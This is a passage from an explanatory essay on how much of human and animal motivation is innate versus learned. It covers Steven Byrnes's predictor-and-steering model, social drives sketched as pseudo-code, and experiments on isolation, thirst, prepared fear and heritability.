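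A predictor then learns to forecast this reaction from whatever is going on in the cortex. Byrnes doesn't commit himself to one learning rule, but the simplest textbook version will do. Let x₁, x₂ and so on be the activity of the cortical neurons that the predictor listens to, w₁, w₂ and so on the strengths of their connections, and y the reaction that the detector actually triggers. The forecast is

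ŷ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

and after each event every connection changes by

wᵢ ← wᵢ + η(y − ŷ)xᵢ

where η is the learning rate. Only connections from active neurons change, because xᵢ is 0 for the rest. Suppose that η is 0.5, that one input represents the concept of a spider, and that its connection starts at 0. The first spider triggers a full reaction (y = 1) that the predictor did not forecast, so the connection rises to 0.5. The second spider raises it to 0.75 and the third to 0.875.

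If someone says, "There's a spider behind you," the detector has nothing to respond to, but the word "spider" activates the concept, and the forecast is 0.875. In Byrnes's scheme the brainstem can react to a forecast alone, so the person flinches. The genes don't encode the word "spider", and the same genes would produce the same flinch in a Finnish speaker who heard the warning in Finnish.

Without a predictor, ordinary value learning would produce this result only briefly, as Byrnes explains in *Social drives 1* (November 2025). Suppose someone sees a spider and closes their eyes. If reward depended only on the detector, the penalty would stop at that moment. Value learning would at first carry over some dread from the sight of the spider, but it would soon correct itself, since being near an unseen spider never brought a penalty. The person would learn that closing their eyes solves the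 problem. If the forecast itself triggers the penalty, the penalty continues while their eyes are closed, so they don't learn this.

The predictor could make the same mistake. When the spider is out of sight, y is 0, so the learning rule would cut the connection from 0.875 to about 0.44. Byrnes therefore proposes that the predictor learns only while the person is attending to what they see. He also proposes that the detector seizes the person's attention. Otherwise, if a spider appeared while someone was daydreaming about Taylor Swift, the predictor would tie the alarm to Taylor Swift.

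Byrnes thinks most of these predictors are small groups of neurons in the amygdala, part of the nucleus accumbens, or the lateral septum. He suspects that the teaching signal reaches them as dopamine and that acetylcholine helps steer attention, but says he doesn't know the details. So the scheme needs many innate parts besides the detector, including the choice of inputs, the teaching signal and a rule for when to learn.

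### Evidence for hard-wired detectors

The scheme depends on detectors that work before the animal has learned what they detect. One of the better cases is the mouse's response to a looming shape. Melis Yilmaz and Markus Meister reported in 2013 that laboratory mice with no experience of hawks ran for shelter or froze when a dark disc expanded on a screen overhead. For humans, the usual evidence comes from newborns. Mark Johnson and colleagues reported in 1991 that babies in their first hour of life turned their heads and eyes further to follow a face-like pattern than to follow the same features scrambled. Later experiments suggest that newborns favour any pattern with more detail in its upper half, so the detector may not be specific to faces.

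Byrnes's account predicts this crudeness, and young geese are a more dramatic example. Between about 13 and 16 hours after hatching, a gosling fixes on a conspicuous object and then follows it. The object is nearly always its mother, but goslings have also fixed on boots and boxes. Byrnes suggests that a simple detector in the midbrain picks out something mother-like and trains a predictor on its exact appearance, and that the training then stops permanently. He says he hasn't read the imprinting research closely enough to know whether this is correct.

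An early behaviour can still depend on experience. Turner cites the psychologist Daniel Lehrman, who criticised Konrad Lorenz in the 1950s for calling a chick's pecking innate when other research had traced it to movements inside the egg. This objection is weaker for the newborns, who had seen almost nothing before the test. But none of these results measures reward, so none shows that the detector would pass the deletion test. Byrnes warns that some of the papers on visual detectors have poor methods, and he isn't certain the superior colliculus does the calculation.

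### Compassion and spite as ten lines of code

Social drives are harder to specify because they depend on what someone else feels. Byrnes first suggested that the brain gets this information largely as a by-product of learning to predict one's own feelings. The thoughts "my stomach is getting punched" and "his stomach is getting punched" activate overlapping patterns in the cortex, so a predictor that has learned to forecast one's own pain should also respond, though weakly, to the sight of someone else's.

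Ordinary learning would cancel the effect of that overlap. Let s be the strength of the connections that both patterns use, m the strength of those used only for "me", and h the strength of those used only for "him". After a person has been punched a few times, s and m are each about 0.5, so watching another man get punched gives a response of s + h = 0.5. But watching doesn't hurt the observer's stomach, so y is 0 each time. If learning continues, the connections settle where s + m = 1 and s + h = 0, and the sympathetic response disappears.

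Byrnes's sketch solves this by switching off learning at the right moments. Detectors for faces, voices, touch and smell all feed one signal in the steering subsystem, which he calls the "thinking of a conspecific" flag (a conspecific is a member of the same species). When the flag is on, the cortex briefly stops attending to the person's own body, so any feeling it then represents is one it associates with the other person. A predictor trained on the person's own pleasure and displeasure reads out that feeling but doesn't learn from it. What happens next depends on two other quantities, which track whether the other person seems a friend or an enemy and how much seems to be at stake.

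Here is the sketch as code, with each line marked by the kind of support it has:

```
cue = face() or voice() or touch() or smell()        # measured in part
person = cue or person_predictor(cortex)             # conjecture
if attending(senses): learn(person_predictor, cue)   # conjecture
attend_to_own_body = not person                      # conjecture
stakes = arousal()                                   # measured signal
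if person:
    theirs = pleasure_predictor(feelings)            # conjecture
    reward += stakes * friend * theirs               # conjecture
else:
    learn(pleasure_predictor, own_pleasure)          # conjecture
```

`feelings` stands for the cortex's model of bodily feeling, and `learn` applies the rule from the spider example. When a friend is in some distress, with `theirs` at −0.6, `friend` at 0.8 and `stakes` at 0.5, the reward is −0.24. The observer would feel better if the friend did. If the sufferer is an enemy, with `friend` at −0.8, the reward is +0.24, which is schadenfreude. If a boss and a neighbour are equally good friends but `stakes` is 0.9 for the boss and 0.3 for the neighbour, the boss's mood matters three times as much.

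Only two of the ten lines rest on measurements, and neither measurement establishes the line's role here. Many animals behave differently towards their own kind from birth or soon after, but nobody has found the single flag. Byrnes guesses that it is in the medial preoptic part of the hypothalamus, and suggests looking for it by finding the face detector and then examining each cell group the detector connects to. Arousal can rise and fall within a second, but the multiplication by `stakes` is Byrnes's addition. He says he is sure of the detectors and predictors, fairly confident about the attention mechanism, and much less confident about this circuit, which he calls oversimplified at best.

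The code also leaves `friend` largely undefined. Byrnes says other social instincts set its value, and he leaves most of them out of the sketch. He suggests that a person shifts towards "friend" when thoughts of them coincide with good things, and he expects many innate circuits to affect the value. As with `looming_blob`, the ten lines call a function that nobody has written, which is partly why they are so short.

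### Four drives from one circuit

Byrnes claims that these lines also explain, with no extra code, why people want to be liked. The circuit responds strongly to eye contact, to a face turning towards the observer, and to someone saying "hey". At those moments the other person is nearly always thinking about the observer. If the other person's pleasure is rewarding mainly at such moments, the observer will learn to seek to be someone the other person enjoys thinking about, which amounts to wanting their approval. *Social drives 1* names four kinds of reward that come from this one circuit.

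| | The other person is thinking of someone or something else | The other person is thinking of me |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy: I want them to be happy | Approval: I want them to like and admire me |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude: I want them to suffer | Provocation: I want to pick a fight |

If this is right, counting drives by their everyday names overstates the length of the specification, because one circuit would produce compassion, spite and much of status-seeking. Byrnes admits that the brain could just as well have used two, three or seven circuits for these. He attributes other social drives, including play, love, lust, loneliness and a drive to be feared, to separate circuits, and thinks humans probably have dozens of innate drives.

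If one circuit produces both compassion and the desire for approval, compassionate people should also crave approval, but the two traits don't seem closely tied. Byrnes explains this by saying that different things set off the circuit in different people. Someone who barely reacts to a voice across the room but does react to eye contact will get most of their reward when others are looking at them, and will end up caring more about approval. He thinks many autistic people have the opposite pattern, because they notice distant people readily but find eye contact so overwhelming that they avoid it. This explanation is plausible, but it lets the theory fit almost any combination of traits. Byrnes also predicts that people with low arousal should have a stronger desire for status relative to their compassion, but says he hasn't checked.

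The evidence for the circuit is mainly everyday experience, and Byrnes has already revised the circuit because of it. He used to think that people want approval in proportion to how much they admire the person giving it. He now thinks it depends on how much seems to be at stake with that person, which changes one variable in the code. In June 2026 he added a note to *[Valence series] 4. Valence & Liking / Admiring*, where he had set out his earlier view, saying that very little of it was still worth reading.

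Animal experiments don't yet decide the matter. Byrnes cites studies in which rats chose the arm of a maze that helped another rat, and freed trapped rats if they were on friendly terms. His ten-line sketch would produce this behaviour, but as he points out, so would a much simpler rule that rewards a rat for hearing another rat's happy squeak. The sketch also predicts that social instincts respond only to what others seem to feel, which might distinguish it from the simpler rule. Byrnes's reasoning is that the steering subsystem can use a signal for pain or fear but can't use the information that someone is looking at a saxophone.

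### Cells that respond to isolation

The best circuit evidence for a social drive concerns the need for company, one of those Byrnes treats separately. Matthews, Nieh and colleagues (2016), in *Dorsal Raphe Dopamine Neurons Represent the Experience of Social Isolation*, studied dopamine neurons in the dorsal raphe, a strip of the brainstem. They isolated male mice for 24 hours, then measured in brain slices how strongly other neurons excited these cells. The inputs were stronger in isolated mice than in mice that had stayed with their cagemates. Moving a whole group to a new cage had no such effect, so novelty alone didn't explain the difference. They found no difference in the ventral tegmental area, the dopamine region best known for reward, but they had only 12 recordings from isolated mice and 8 from the others.

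Researchers then recorded from the dorsal raphe cells in nine living mice. The neurons responded more when a mouse first met a young mouse after isolation than after living in a group. They also responded more to the young mouse than to an unfamiliar object.

When light switched the cells on, eleven mice spent more time near another mouse, which looks like a reward for company. But mice would not poke their noses into a port to get the stimulation, and they avoided the part of a chamber where they had received it. Matthews and colleagues interpret this as something like loneliness, an unpleasant state that makes company more attractive. Silencing the cells reduced mice's interest in other mice after a day alone but had no detectable effect on group-housed mice. Some of these results are fragile. The avoidance test, for example, had six mice in each group and p-values of 0.04 and 0.05.

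In *Separable dorsal raphe dopamine projections mimic the facets of a loneliness-like state* (Lee, Matthews and colleagues, 2025), a partly overlapping team used light to stimulate the dorsal raphe dopamine cells' connections to three regions separately. Stimulating the connection to the central amygdala made mice more sociable. Stimulating the connection to the posterior basolateral amygdala made mice avoid the place where they received the light (14 mice, compared with 8 controls). Stimulating the connection to the bed nucleus of the stria terminalis made mice rear up and explore more when another mouse was in the cage. About half of the cells that reach the central amygdala also reach the bed nucleus, but few of either group reach the posterior basolateral amygdala. The social drive apparently has at least two outputs, one that punishes and one that makes company attractive, and hunger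 seems to work in a similar way.

The need itself may be represented in the hypothalamus. Liu and colleagues compared several strains of mice, chose one called FVB/NJ that was very sensitive to isolation, and found two groups of neurons in the preoptic nucleus. According to their 2023 preprint, *A Hypothalamic Circuit Underlying the Dynamic Control of Social Homeostasis*, one group is active during isolation and drives the need for company, and the other is active during reunion and signals that the mouse has had enough. The two groups are directly connected. The published version (2025) compares them to the neurons that control hunger and fullness. Mice also need touch to register that they have company. Using such a sensitive strain helps in finding these cells, but it is a poor guide to how strong the drive is in other mice, let alone people. Lee and colleagues do cite an imaging study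 in which ten hours of isolation heightened the human midbrain's response to social cues.

The need for company therefore takes about three lines:

```
need = max(0, need + a - b*touch)      # measured: two cell groups, touch
reward -= c * need                     # inferred from place avoidance
value_of_company += d * need           # inferred from stimulation
```

There is evidence from cells for every line, although the values of a, b, c and d are unknown and the arithmetic is a guess. This drive is much easier to write than compassion because, as far as these experiments show, it can rely on touch and doesn't need the concept of a friend.

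Matthews and colleagues found that stimulating the cells increased sociability more in dominant mice than in subordinate ones, and that silencing them after isolation also had more effect in dominant mice. In 15 recordings from isolated mice, the inputs had strengthened more in mice that had lived with more cagemates, and the number of cagemates explained about half of the variation. Matthews and colleagues can't tell whether the differences in the brain cause rank or rank causes the differences. Lee and colleagues found no relation between rank and the avoidance they produced. But if Matthews and colleagues' results hold up, `c` and `d` depend on an animal's social history.

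### Short code with individual meanings

A predictor takes little information to specify. It needs four entries, which say where its inputs come from, what its teaching signal is, where its output goes and when it learns. If each entry names one of 3,000 cell types, it takes 11.6 bits, so a predictor takes about 46 bits. A thousand predictors, the top of the range that Marblestone mentions, would take about 6 kilobytes, the size of 120 lines of code. The learning rule is extra but needs stating only once, and the detectors that supply the teaching signals would probably take far more space.

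The predictors' learned connection strengths contain much more information than their wiring. If one predictor receives input from 10,000 cortical neurons and stores each connection strength in 8 bits, the strengths take up 10 kilobytes, more than the wiring of all thousand predictors. These strengths aren't part of the reward specification, because the genome doesn't contain them. But reward depends on them, so the brain's reward function is larger than the part the genome specifies.

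Social drives are less legible than hunger because they depend on learned concepts. Besides the code for hunger, a reader needs only a few current settings. A reader of the ten lines for compassion would also need to know whom this individual regards as a friend, and whether a stranger, a slave or a teddy bear triggers the flag at all. *Social drives 1* discusses two kinds of error, indifference to people in great distress and strong concern for objects that feel nothing. Two goslings with identical genes could have the same code, but one could get its reward from following a goose and the other from following a boot.

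Even a reader who knows all this could misjudge the behaviour the code encourages. The penalty for a friend's suffering stops when the friend recovers, but it also stops when the observer looks away, decides the friend is fine, or comes to see them as an enemy. Byrnes thinks people do all three, and that the wish for approval is part of why they don't always do so.

Researchers may have an easier way to find what triggers a drive than decoding 10,000 connection strengths. In Byrnes's account, the genome fixes the line that carries each predictor's output, and the steering subsystem reacts to that line in the same way in everyone. An experimenter who found the line for "thinking of a conspecific" could record when it is active in a particular animal without knowing how its cortex represents other animals. The recordings would show what triggers the drive in the cases tested, but predicting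 a new case would still require knowing what the animal has learned.

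## Separating innate drives from learned ones

Humans need 13 vitamins. Hunger, thirst and the appetite for salt took about eight lines of code each, so an innate appetite for every vitamin would add about a hundred lines to the specification. In the 1960s the psychologist Paul Rozin found that rats short of thiamine (vitamin B1) have no inborn taste for it. They come to dislike the food they have been eating, try new foods, and stick with one that makes them feel better. One rule, which makes rats like flavours followed by recovery and dislike flavours followed by illness, can handle thiamine and many other nutrients, so rats don't need most of those hundred lines.

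Each motive that turns out to be learned therefore shortens the innate list, but the motive rarely disappears from the list altogether, because learning needs a teaching signal. In the thiamine case, the genome still has to provide a signal for feeling ill.

### Four tests for innateness

The most direct test is to raise an animal with no chance to learn a motive and see whether the motive appears anyway. Salt provides an unusually clean example. In a 2013 study, Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge squirted an intensely salty solution into rats' mouths whenever a lever slid into the cage, and the rats learned to avoid the lever. They then used drugs to make the rats short of sodium for the first time in their lives. When the lever next appeared, the rats approached and nibbled it, before they had tasted any salt while short of sodium. Nothing in their past could have taught them to approach the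 lever, so the rule that makes salt good when sodium is low must be innate.

Experimenters rarely control an animal's history so completely, as Lehrman's objection about the chick in its egg shows. A missing response is also hard to interpret. An animal raised in darkness may ignore a looming shape because its vision hasn't developed, even if its genome specifies a fear of looming shapes.

Testing newborns leaves less time for learning, but rats start to learn before birth. *Detection of novelty by perinatal rats* (Mickley, 2000) describes an experiment in which researchers injected apple juice into the amniotic fluid of rat fetuses on the 20th day of pregnancy. As young adults, these rats drank more apple juice than rats that had received saline. In another experiment, pregnant rats ate garlic, and their pups had a stronger preference for its smell 12 days after birth. Someone who tested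 only those pups might have concluded that the preference was innate.

It is also easy to mislabel what a newborn wants. Rat pups deprived of milk later take in more, but at 6 days old they seem to do so mainly from thirst rather than hunger. *Effects of hydrational state on ingestion in infant rats* reports that infusions of either milk or saline reduced the intake of deprived 6-day-old pups, whereas only milk did so at 15 days. A drive's absence at birth is even weaker evidence about whether it is learned. Sexual interest in humans appears years after birth, and people don't conclude from the delay that it is learned.

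In cross-fostering, an animal grows up with a mother of another strain or species. If it behaves like its genetic parents, researchers usually credit the genes, but its own mother's womb may also have shaped its behavior. Darlene Francis and colleagues tested this in 2003 with two inbred strains of mice that differ in behaviors such as how readily they explore open spaces. Mice raised from birth by a foster mother of the other strain still behaved like their own strain. When the researchers also transferred mice as embryos into the other strain's womb, the mice behaved like the foster strain on several tests.

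Researchers can also stimulate a group of cells and see whether a motive appears, but that motive may be learned rather than innate. In 2012 Xu Liu, Steve Ramirez and colleagues labelled the hippocampal cells that were active while mice learned to fear a box. The mice later froze in a different box when the researchers switched on those cells with light.

Stimulating the hypothalamus can also mislead. In the 1960s Elliot Valenstein and colleagues found sites where an electric current made rats eat. When they took the food away and kept stimulating, many of the rats began to drink or gnaw wood instead. The current spread to many kinds of cell, which modern methods avoid, but the drive it seemed to evoke depended partly on what was available to the rat. Chen and Macosko include déjà vu, which few people would call a drive, among the experiences that stimulation in the human midbrain and hypothalamus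 has produced.

### Learning to look for water

Thirst seems as likely as any drive to be innate, but seeking water when dehydrated appears to depend on experience. Myers and Hall (2001), in *Effects of prior experience with dehydration and water on the time course*, note that dehydrated rats as young as two days old swallow more when water is delivered into their mouths. Hall, Arnold and Myers (2000), in *The Acquisition of an Appetite*, found that dehydrated rats of weaning age do not seek water. When the experimenters prevented early experience of dehydration, water-seeking developed later than usual. A single pairing of water with dehydration was enough to establish it.

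Rats normally get the experience they need after weaning, when they start to eat dry food. Myers and Hall tried to find out which part of it matters. Neither dehydration alone nor water alone changed how the rats drank in a later test. Rats that had started drinking while dehydrated drank a larger share of their water early in that test, but no more in total.

Food gives a similar result. In *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward*, Burton and Balleine (2022) report that Changizi and colleagues found that food-deprived rat pups did not seek food unless they had already encountered it while deprived. In an older study by Moll, young rats deprived of food for the first time ate too little to meet their ordinary needs, let alone make up the shortfall. They ate more over later presentations of food.

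There is some evidence on the other side. Phifer, Denzinger and Hall (1991) found that pups could feed efficiently from a restricted source at three days old, and that deprived or dehydrated pups took in more than others. Perhaps a pup already next to its food has little need to seek it. In the grant summary on Grantome, Hall's group also limits its claim to thirst caused by cells losing water, and proposes comparing this with thirst caused by a loss of fluid outside the cells.

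These results are evidence about value more than reward. An untrained rat fails to approach water because its V for approaching water is still low, and V isn't part of the reward specification. The innate part is the reward a dehydrated rat gets from drinking, and one pairing could hardly be enough for learning unless that reward were strong. The hunger and thirst program never contained a rule for finding a water bottle, so these results don't change its length. A researcher who treated water-seeking as the test of innate thirst would have wrongly removed thirst from the list of innate drives.

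The pleasure of a food's taste is a better example of something that should be classed as learned rather than innate. In the experiments that Burton and Balleine review, rats deprived of a nutrient taste a flavour while they receive that nutrient, sometimes through a tube into the stomach or a vein. They later consume more of that flavour than rats that received the flavour and the nutrient separately, and they lick and swallow at the taste as they would at a food they like. The effect depends on deprivation, so the body's needs, as well as the nutrient, affect what the animal learns to like.

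The program's `estimate` function has fixed terms for sweetness and fat, and these experiments suggest adding a learned term:

```
estimate = d*mouth.sweet + e*mouth.fat + flavour_predictor(mouth)
learn(flavour_predictor, gut.nutrients)
```

This adds one line to the program, but the genome doesn't have to specify the flavour of lentils or cheese, and the same line works for foods that didn't exist when the species evolved.

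Balleine reported in 1992 that rats trained to press a lever for food while well fed did not press faster when they became hungry, unless they had previously eaten that food while hungry. Hunger's effect on the action therefore depended on learning. This is another reason to think that the signal that teaches an animal what to like differs from the signal that controls what it does.

In humans, even the feeling of hunger may depend on learning. In *Hunger, Satiety, and Their Vulnerabilities*, Stevenson and Boutelle (2024) propose that children learn that a rumbling stomach or the arrival of lunchtime means food will be good now. Their evidence includes the case of Henry Molaison, who lost most of his ability to form memories after surgeons removed parts of both temporal lobes. Over six days, he rated how he felt before and after meals on a 100-point scale from very hungry to very full, and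 his ratings stayed around 50. Eight comparison subjects all felt fuller after eating. When he was offered a second main meal almost immediately after the first, he ate everything but the salad, and his rating rose to 75.

His hypothalamus may still have produced a hunger signal. He ate when food was in front of him, and someone with his injuries may be bad at rating any feeling. The surgery also removed much of his amygdala, where Byrnes puts most of the short-term predictors. The case fits better with the view that people learn to recognise hunger than with the view that they learn to be hungry.

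### Prepared fear

Rhesus monkeys raised in the laboratory usually show little fear of snakes, but they can learn it by watching others. *Generalization of socially transmitted and instructed avoidance* describes an experiment by Mineka and colleagues in which six young monkeys without this fear watched their parents react to real, toy and model snakes. Five of them readily became afraid, and their fear extended to new places.

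Cook and Mineka (1989), in *Observational Conditioning of Fear to Fear-Relevant Versus Fear-Irrelevant Stimuli in Rhesus Monkeys*, asked whether monkeys would learn to fear anything that frightened another monkey. They spliced videotapes so that the same frightened monkey seemed to be reacting to toy snakes, a toy crocodile, flowers or a toy rabbit. Each observer monkey watched one kind of tape over 12 sessions. The observers learned to fear the snakes and the crocodile but not the flowers or the rabbit.

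The bias seems to be specific to fear. In a 1990 follow-up, Cook and Mineka had monkeys use the videotaped snakes and flowers as cues in a difficult task with food as the reward. The monkeys learned equally quickly with either, so flowers on a screen are probably not harder to notice or remember.

So the fear is learned, but the monkeys were ready to learn it about some things and not others. Psychologists call this preparedness. It has an awkward consequence for anyone who hopes that learning will shorten the innate list. A fully innate fear of snakes and a prepared one might look like this:

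```
if snakelike(): reward -= 10                        # innate

if companion_is_afraid():                           # prepared
    learn(fear_predictor, alarm, rate=fast if snakelike() else slow)
```

The prepared version is longer, and it still calls `snakelike`, which is probably the longest part of either version. Deleting `snakelike` from the prepared version changes the monkey's later reward around snakes, so the detector passes the deletion test. Learning from companions would shorten the specification only if the same lines replaced detectors for many other dangers.

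The detector might be crude enough to cover reptiles in general, which would explain the crocodile, or it might not exist in this form. *Understanding animal fears* reports that few people had ever had a bad experience with an animal they feared, but that their ratings of how unpredictable and uncontrollable the animals were accounted for 98% and 94% of the variance in fear across animals. These percentages add up to far more than 100, so the two ratings must overlap almost completely. It's also unclear whether the ratings or the fear came first, since people who are afraid of snakes might rate them as unpredictable because of that fear. If the sense of uncontrollability comes first, the brain could use one general rule instead of a list of dangerous animals.

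In *Fears, Phobias, and Preparedness*, Ohman and Mineka (2001) propose a dedicated fear module, centred on the amygdala, that is automatic, hard to override by thinking, and selectively sensitive to ancestral dangers. Byrnes counts the amygdala as part of the learning subsystem, so he would have to locate the selectivity elsewhere, such as in a brainstem detector that trains the amygdala. The review *Are Humans Prepared to Detect, Fear, and Avoid Snakes?* finds no clear evidence yet that primates have a working visual route of this kind below the cortex. It still expects responses to snakes to have both innate and learned parts. For example, white-faced capuchin infants as young as one month give alarm calls at live snakes, and they develop more detailed recognition of predators later.

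### How few drives would be enough

Barto's distinction between primary and secondary rewards defines which rewards count as innate, but it doesn't establish how many there are. Status, revenge and the love of music could be secondary, like money, or each could have its own innate circuitry.

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and the brain, argues for a small set. He thinks that hunger, thirst, pain and sex are too easily satisfied to train a whole brain, because an animal that has eaten gets no further guidance from its hunger. He gives the main role to curiosity and empowerment, a general drive to have control over one's own future. The usual formula for empowerment in a state s is

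E(s) = max I(A; S′ | s)

where A is the agent's action, S′ is the state that results, I is the mutual information between them in bits, and the maximum is over all ways of choosing actions. If each action has a certain outcome, this is the logarithm (base 2) of the number of different states the agent can reach. Someone who can reach eight rooms has 3 bits of empowerment, a prisoner who can reach two corners of a cell has 1 bit, and a dead person has none.

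On this account, humans need no innate concept of death to avoid it, because death reduces empowerment to zero. Byrnes accepted that avoiding death is mostly a learned goal, and changed his example to avoiding injury, which pain innately drives people to do. He and Cannell still disagree about status and revenge. Cannell thinks people learn to want status because it brings control, whereas Byrnes thinks a drive for status leads people to want control. Cannell treats revenge as ordinary planning by someone who is angry, so it needs only an innate anger circuit. Byrnes thinks people seek revenge because they feel a burning desire for it, sometimes sacrificing every other goal, which doesn't look like the result of working out that revenge is useful.

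Cannell cites the dopamine released on winning a bet as evidence for empowerment, since no innate drive is involved. But a person who has learned to value money would have a positive prediction error on winning, as in the formula for δ, even without a drive for control. Cannell also acknowledges that measures of curiosity fit some data from Atari games and Minecraft better than empowerment does.

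Byrnes points out that an agent driven only by curiosity could spend its life studying the colours of pebbles or running an endlessly complicated calculation in its head, so he would add a drive to attend to people and their speech. Cannell thinks that empowerment avoids this problem, because studying pebbles gives the agent very little control.

The formula for empowerment fits on one line, but it uses a model of what each action would lead to, and the agent has to learn that model. Two people with the same formula and different beliefs would get different rewards in the same room, so a reader couldn't calculate a person's reward without knowing what that person believes. Cannell's list is also longer than the headline suggests. It keeps the bodily drives, and he agrees that anger and empathy have some innate circuitry.

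Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Turner set out in *The shard theory of human values* (2022), also starts from simple rewards. When a baby tastes juice and gets reward from the sugar, whatever it was just thinking and doing becomes more likely in similar situations, such as reaching for a pouch when it sees one. Over time these tendencies become a "shard", a set of learned influences on decisions that steers the baby towards juice whenever juice seems relevant. Adults have many shards, and bargaining among them shapes their decisions. Their values can be far more complicated than the rewards that produced them, and they needn't want reward itself.

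This explains how a short specification could lead to elaborate values. It doesn't show that the specification is short, because the same mechanism works with five rewards or five hundred. If the genome can't refer to learned concepts, that limits which rewards are possible, but the genome could still specify rewards for any number of sensory cues.

Chen and Macosko firmly believe there are many innate drives. They write that compassion, social bonding and curiosity are innate drives of the steering subsystem, but cite no experiment for this claim. Byrnes also expects many, but thinks a single reaction circuit might underlie schadenfreude, revenge and pride. He leans against this because eye contact seems to have its own detector, and disgust seems to come in two slightly different forms with different facial expressions.

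He also suggests how both sides could be right. If someone ranked every innate reaction by its importance to human social emotions, the top two or three might reproduce the most obvious features of those emotions, and another 500 might account for subtle details. An observer who wanted only the obvious features would call the specification short, so the disagreement would be about how much error to tolerate.

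The psychologist Cecilia Heyes goes further in the other direction, arguing in *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018) that people acquire imitation, mindreading and language from their culture through general learning. She thinks humans inherit a modest set of traits, including a tolerant temperament, a tendency to attend to faces and voices, and more powerful general learning and memory. But most of what she attributes to culture is ways of thinking, which would not be in the reward specification even if they were innate.

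One could extend her argument to motives and say that children absorb kindness as a default assumption of the society around them, without any reward. Byrnes replies that there is no culture in which it has never occurred to anyone to be mean or dishonest. He thinks that people are kind because they want to be, and that children imitate others because they want to, either to get something they already wanted or because they admire the person. Cultural learning would then depend on innate drives at every step, though perhaps only on a few of them.

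### Heritability and the number of drives

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, objected to shard theory in *The heritability of human values* (2022). Twin studies find that genes account for a moderate share of the differences between people in political attitudes, religiosity and interests. Growing up in the same home generally has a smaller effect, and the genetic share tends to rise with age. Miller argued that this is hard to explain if the genome provides only simple rewards and each person builds their values from experience.

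Heritability is a ratio:

h² = Var(G) / Var(P)

The heritability of a trait, h², is Var(G)/Var(P), where Var(P) is how much the trait varies in a population and Var(G) is the part of that variation that comes from genetic differences. Identical twins share nearly all their genetic variants and fraternal twins about half, so a simple estimate of h² is twice the difference between their correlations. If identical twins correlate at 0.5 on some measure of values and fraternal twins at 0.25, the estimate is 2 × (0.5 − 0.25) = 0.5. The estimated effect of a shared home is 2 × 0.25 − 0.5 = 0.

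A ratio of variances can't count drives. Hunger would have a heritability of zero if everyone had exactly the same hunger circuit, even though the genome specifies that circuit. Suppose instead that n drives affect a trait, and that genetic differences in each drive contribute a variance of v. If other causes contribute nv, then

h² = nv / (nv + nv) = 0.5

for one drive or a hundred. The trait doesn't have to be close to any drive either. Twin studies find that genes influence how much television children watch, and evolution had no opportunity to install a drive for television. Genes can affect it through restlessness, eyesight, sociability and much else.

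A defender of shard theory can therefore accept Miller's numbers. Genetic differences in the strength of a few simple rewards, or in how quickly a person learns, would affect people's politics and religion and make identical twins more alike. The small effect of the home is harder to dismiss, because it is evidence against the view that children simply absorb their parents' values. Byrnes's explanation is that people keep learning as adults, so habits their parents encouraged fade unless the person's own drives support them. People could still learn a great deal from the wider culture. Twin studies can't detect most of that learning, because nearly all the twins in a study live in the same country at the same time.

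Twin studies could provide evidence about how many innate drives there are if they looked at several motives together. In Byrnes's sketch, one circuit produces both compassion and the wish for approval. If the genetic influences on these two motives turned out to be unrelated, a version of the circuit with a single strength setting would be wrong. That result wouldn't rule out his actual version, because it lets different triggers set off the circuit in different people.

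### Drives that change strength

An innate drive can change a lot over a lifetime, and some of the changes look like learning. Hunger is the simplest case, because it can rise and fall as leptin tracks the body's energy stores. The changes at puberty seem less reversible. Kalynn Schulz, Cheryl Sisk and colleagues reported in 2004 that male hamsters without testosterone during adolescence mated less as adults, even when they received testosterone later. The hormone seems to have a lasting effect on the mating circuit if it is present during adolescence.

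Social experience can have a similar effect. In 2020 Stefanos Stagkourakis and colleagues found that connections to one group of neurons in the hypothalamus had grown stronger in male mice that became more aggressive after winning fights on successive days. Strengthening the connections with light increased the effect of winning, and weakening them reduced it. About a quarter of the mice didn't respond to winning, although all the mice came from the same inbred strain. Those that didn't respond had less testosterone, and extra testosterone made them respond.

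A rough program for the three effects is

```
hunger_gain = a - b*leptin
if adolescent: mating_gain += c*testosterone
if won_fight: attack_gain += d*testosterone
```

The arithmetic is a guess, but each line is short, and none needs a learned concept if the brain can detect a win from simple signals from the opponent. The line about fighting belongs in the reward specification only if attacking is rewarding. It probably is for some males, since Annegret Falkner and colleagues found in 2016 that male mice would poke a port for the chance to attack a weaker male.

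Chen and Macosko's distinction between updating a variable and learning in the cortex is less clear in the mice that won fights, because connections in their hypothalamus strengthened by the same general process that researchers associate with memory. The two differ in how much a change can store. If the connections all strengthen together, they store one number, which researchers could measure, but if each connection changed separately, the hypothalamus could be storing who the opponent was.

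Diet may also alter the settings. Medical Xpress' *Food quality can re-wire young appetite control* (2007) reports that William Colmers of the University of Alberta found changes in the brain's appetite signals between the time a rat is weaned and the time it starts to forage. He concluded that the system adapts to changing food sources at least once in life. In people, Stevenson and Boutelle describe a trial in which 50 lean students ate a breakfast high in sugar and saturated fat for five days while 50 others ate a healthier one. Compared with the second group, the first group's ratings of hunger and fullness changed less over a test breakfast at the end of the trial than at the start. Stevenson and Boutelle suspect that the hippocampus is responsible, in which case the diet would have changed what the students had learned about hunger and not the innate program, but the ratings can't distinguish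 between the two.

### The learned share

There is no defensible figure for the share of human motivation that is learned. Byrnes's learning subsystem takes up more than 90% of the brain's volume, but its size doesn't show how much of motivation is learned. Tinca Polderman and colleagues (2015), in *Meta-analysis of the heritability of human traits based on fifty years of twin studies*, found an average heritability of 49% across 17,804 traits, but heritability is the share of the differences between people that is attributed to genetic differences, and most of the traits have nothing to do with motives.

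The learned share is much higher if we count information. A predictor takes about 46 bits to specify, and the 10,000 connection strengths it learns take up 80,000 bits, so 99.9% of its content is learned. If we count sources of reward, the learned share is zero, because on Barto's definition every learned reward gets its value from an innate one. If we count motives by their everyday names, the share depends on whether we list wanting money, wanting a salary and wanting a raise separately.

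A better attempt would fix a list of motives in one species and test each by controlled upbringing. Researchers have run such tests on only a few motives, including the search for water, the search for food and the fear of snakes. Even then, the result for each motive could not be given as a percentage innate and a percentage learned, because the two parts seem to multiply. Suppose a rat's effort to find water equals its level of dehydration times the strength of a learned link between dehydration and water. A rat with a dehydration level of 0.8 and a link of 0.5 makes an effort of 0.4. If either is 0, the effort is 0. The 0.4 cannot be divided into an innate part and a learned part, just as a field's area cannot be divided into a part from its length and a part from its width.

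## Testing whether a mapped circuit can be read

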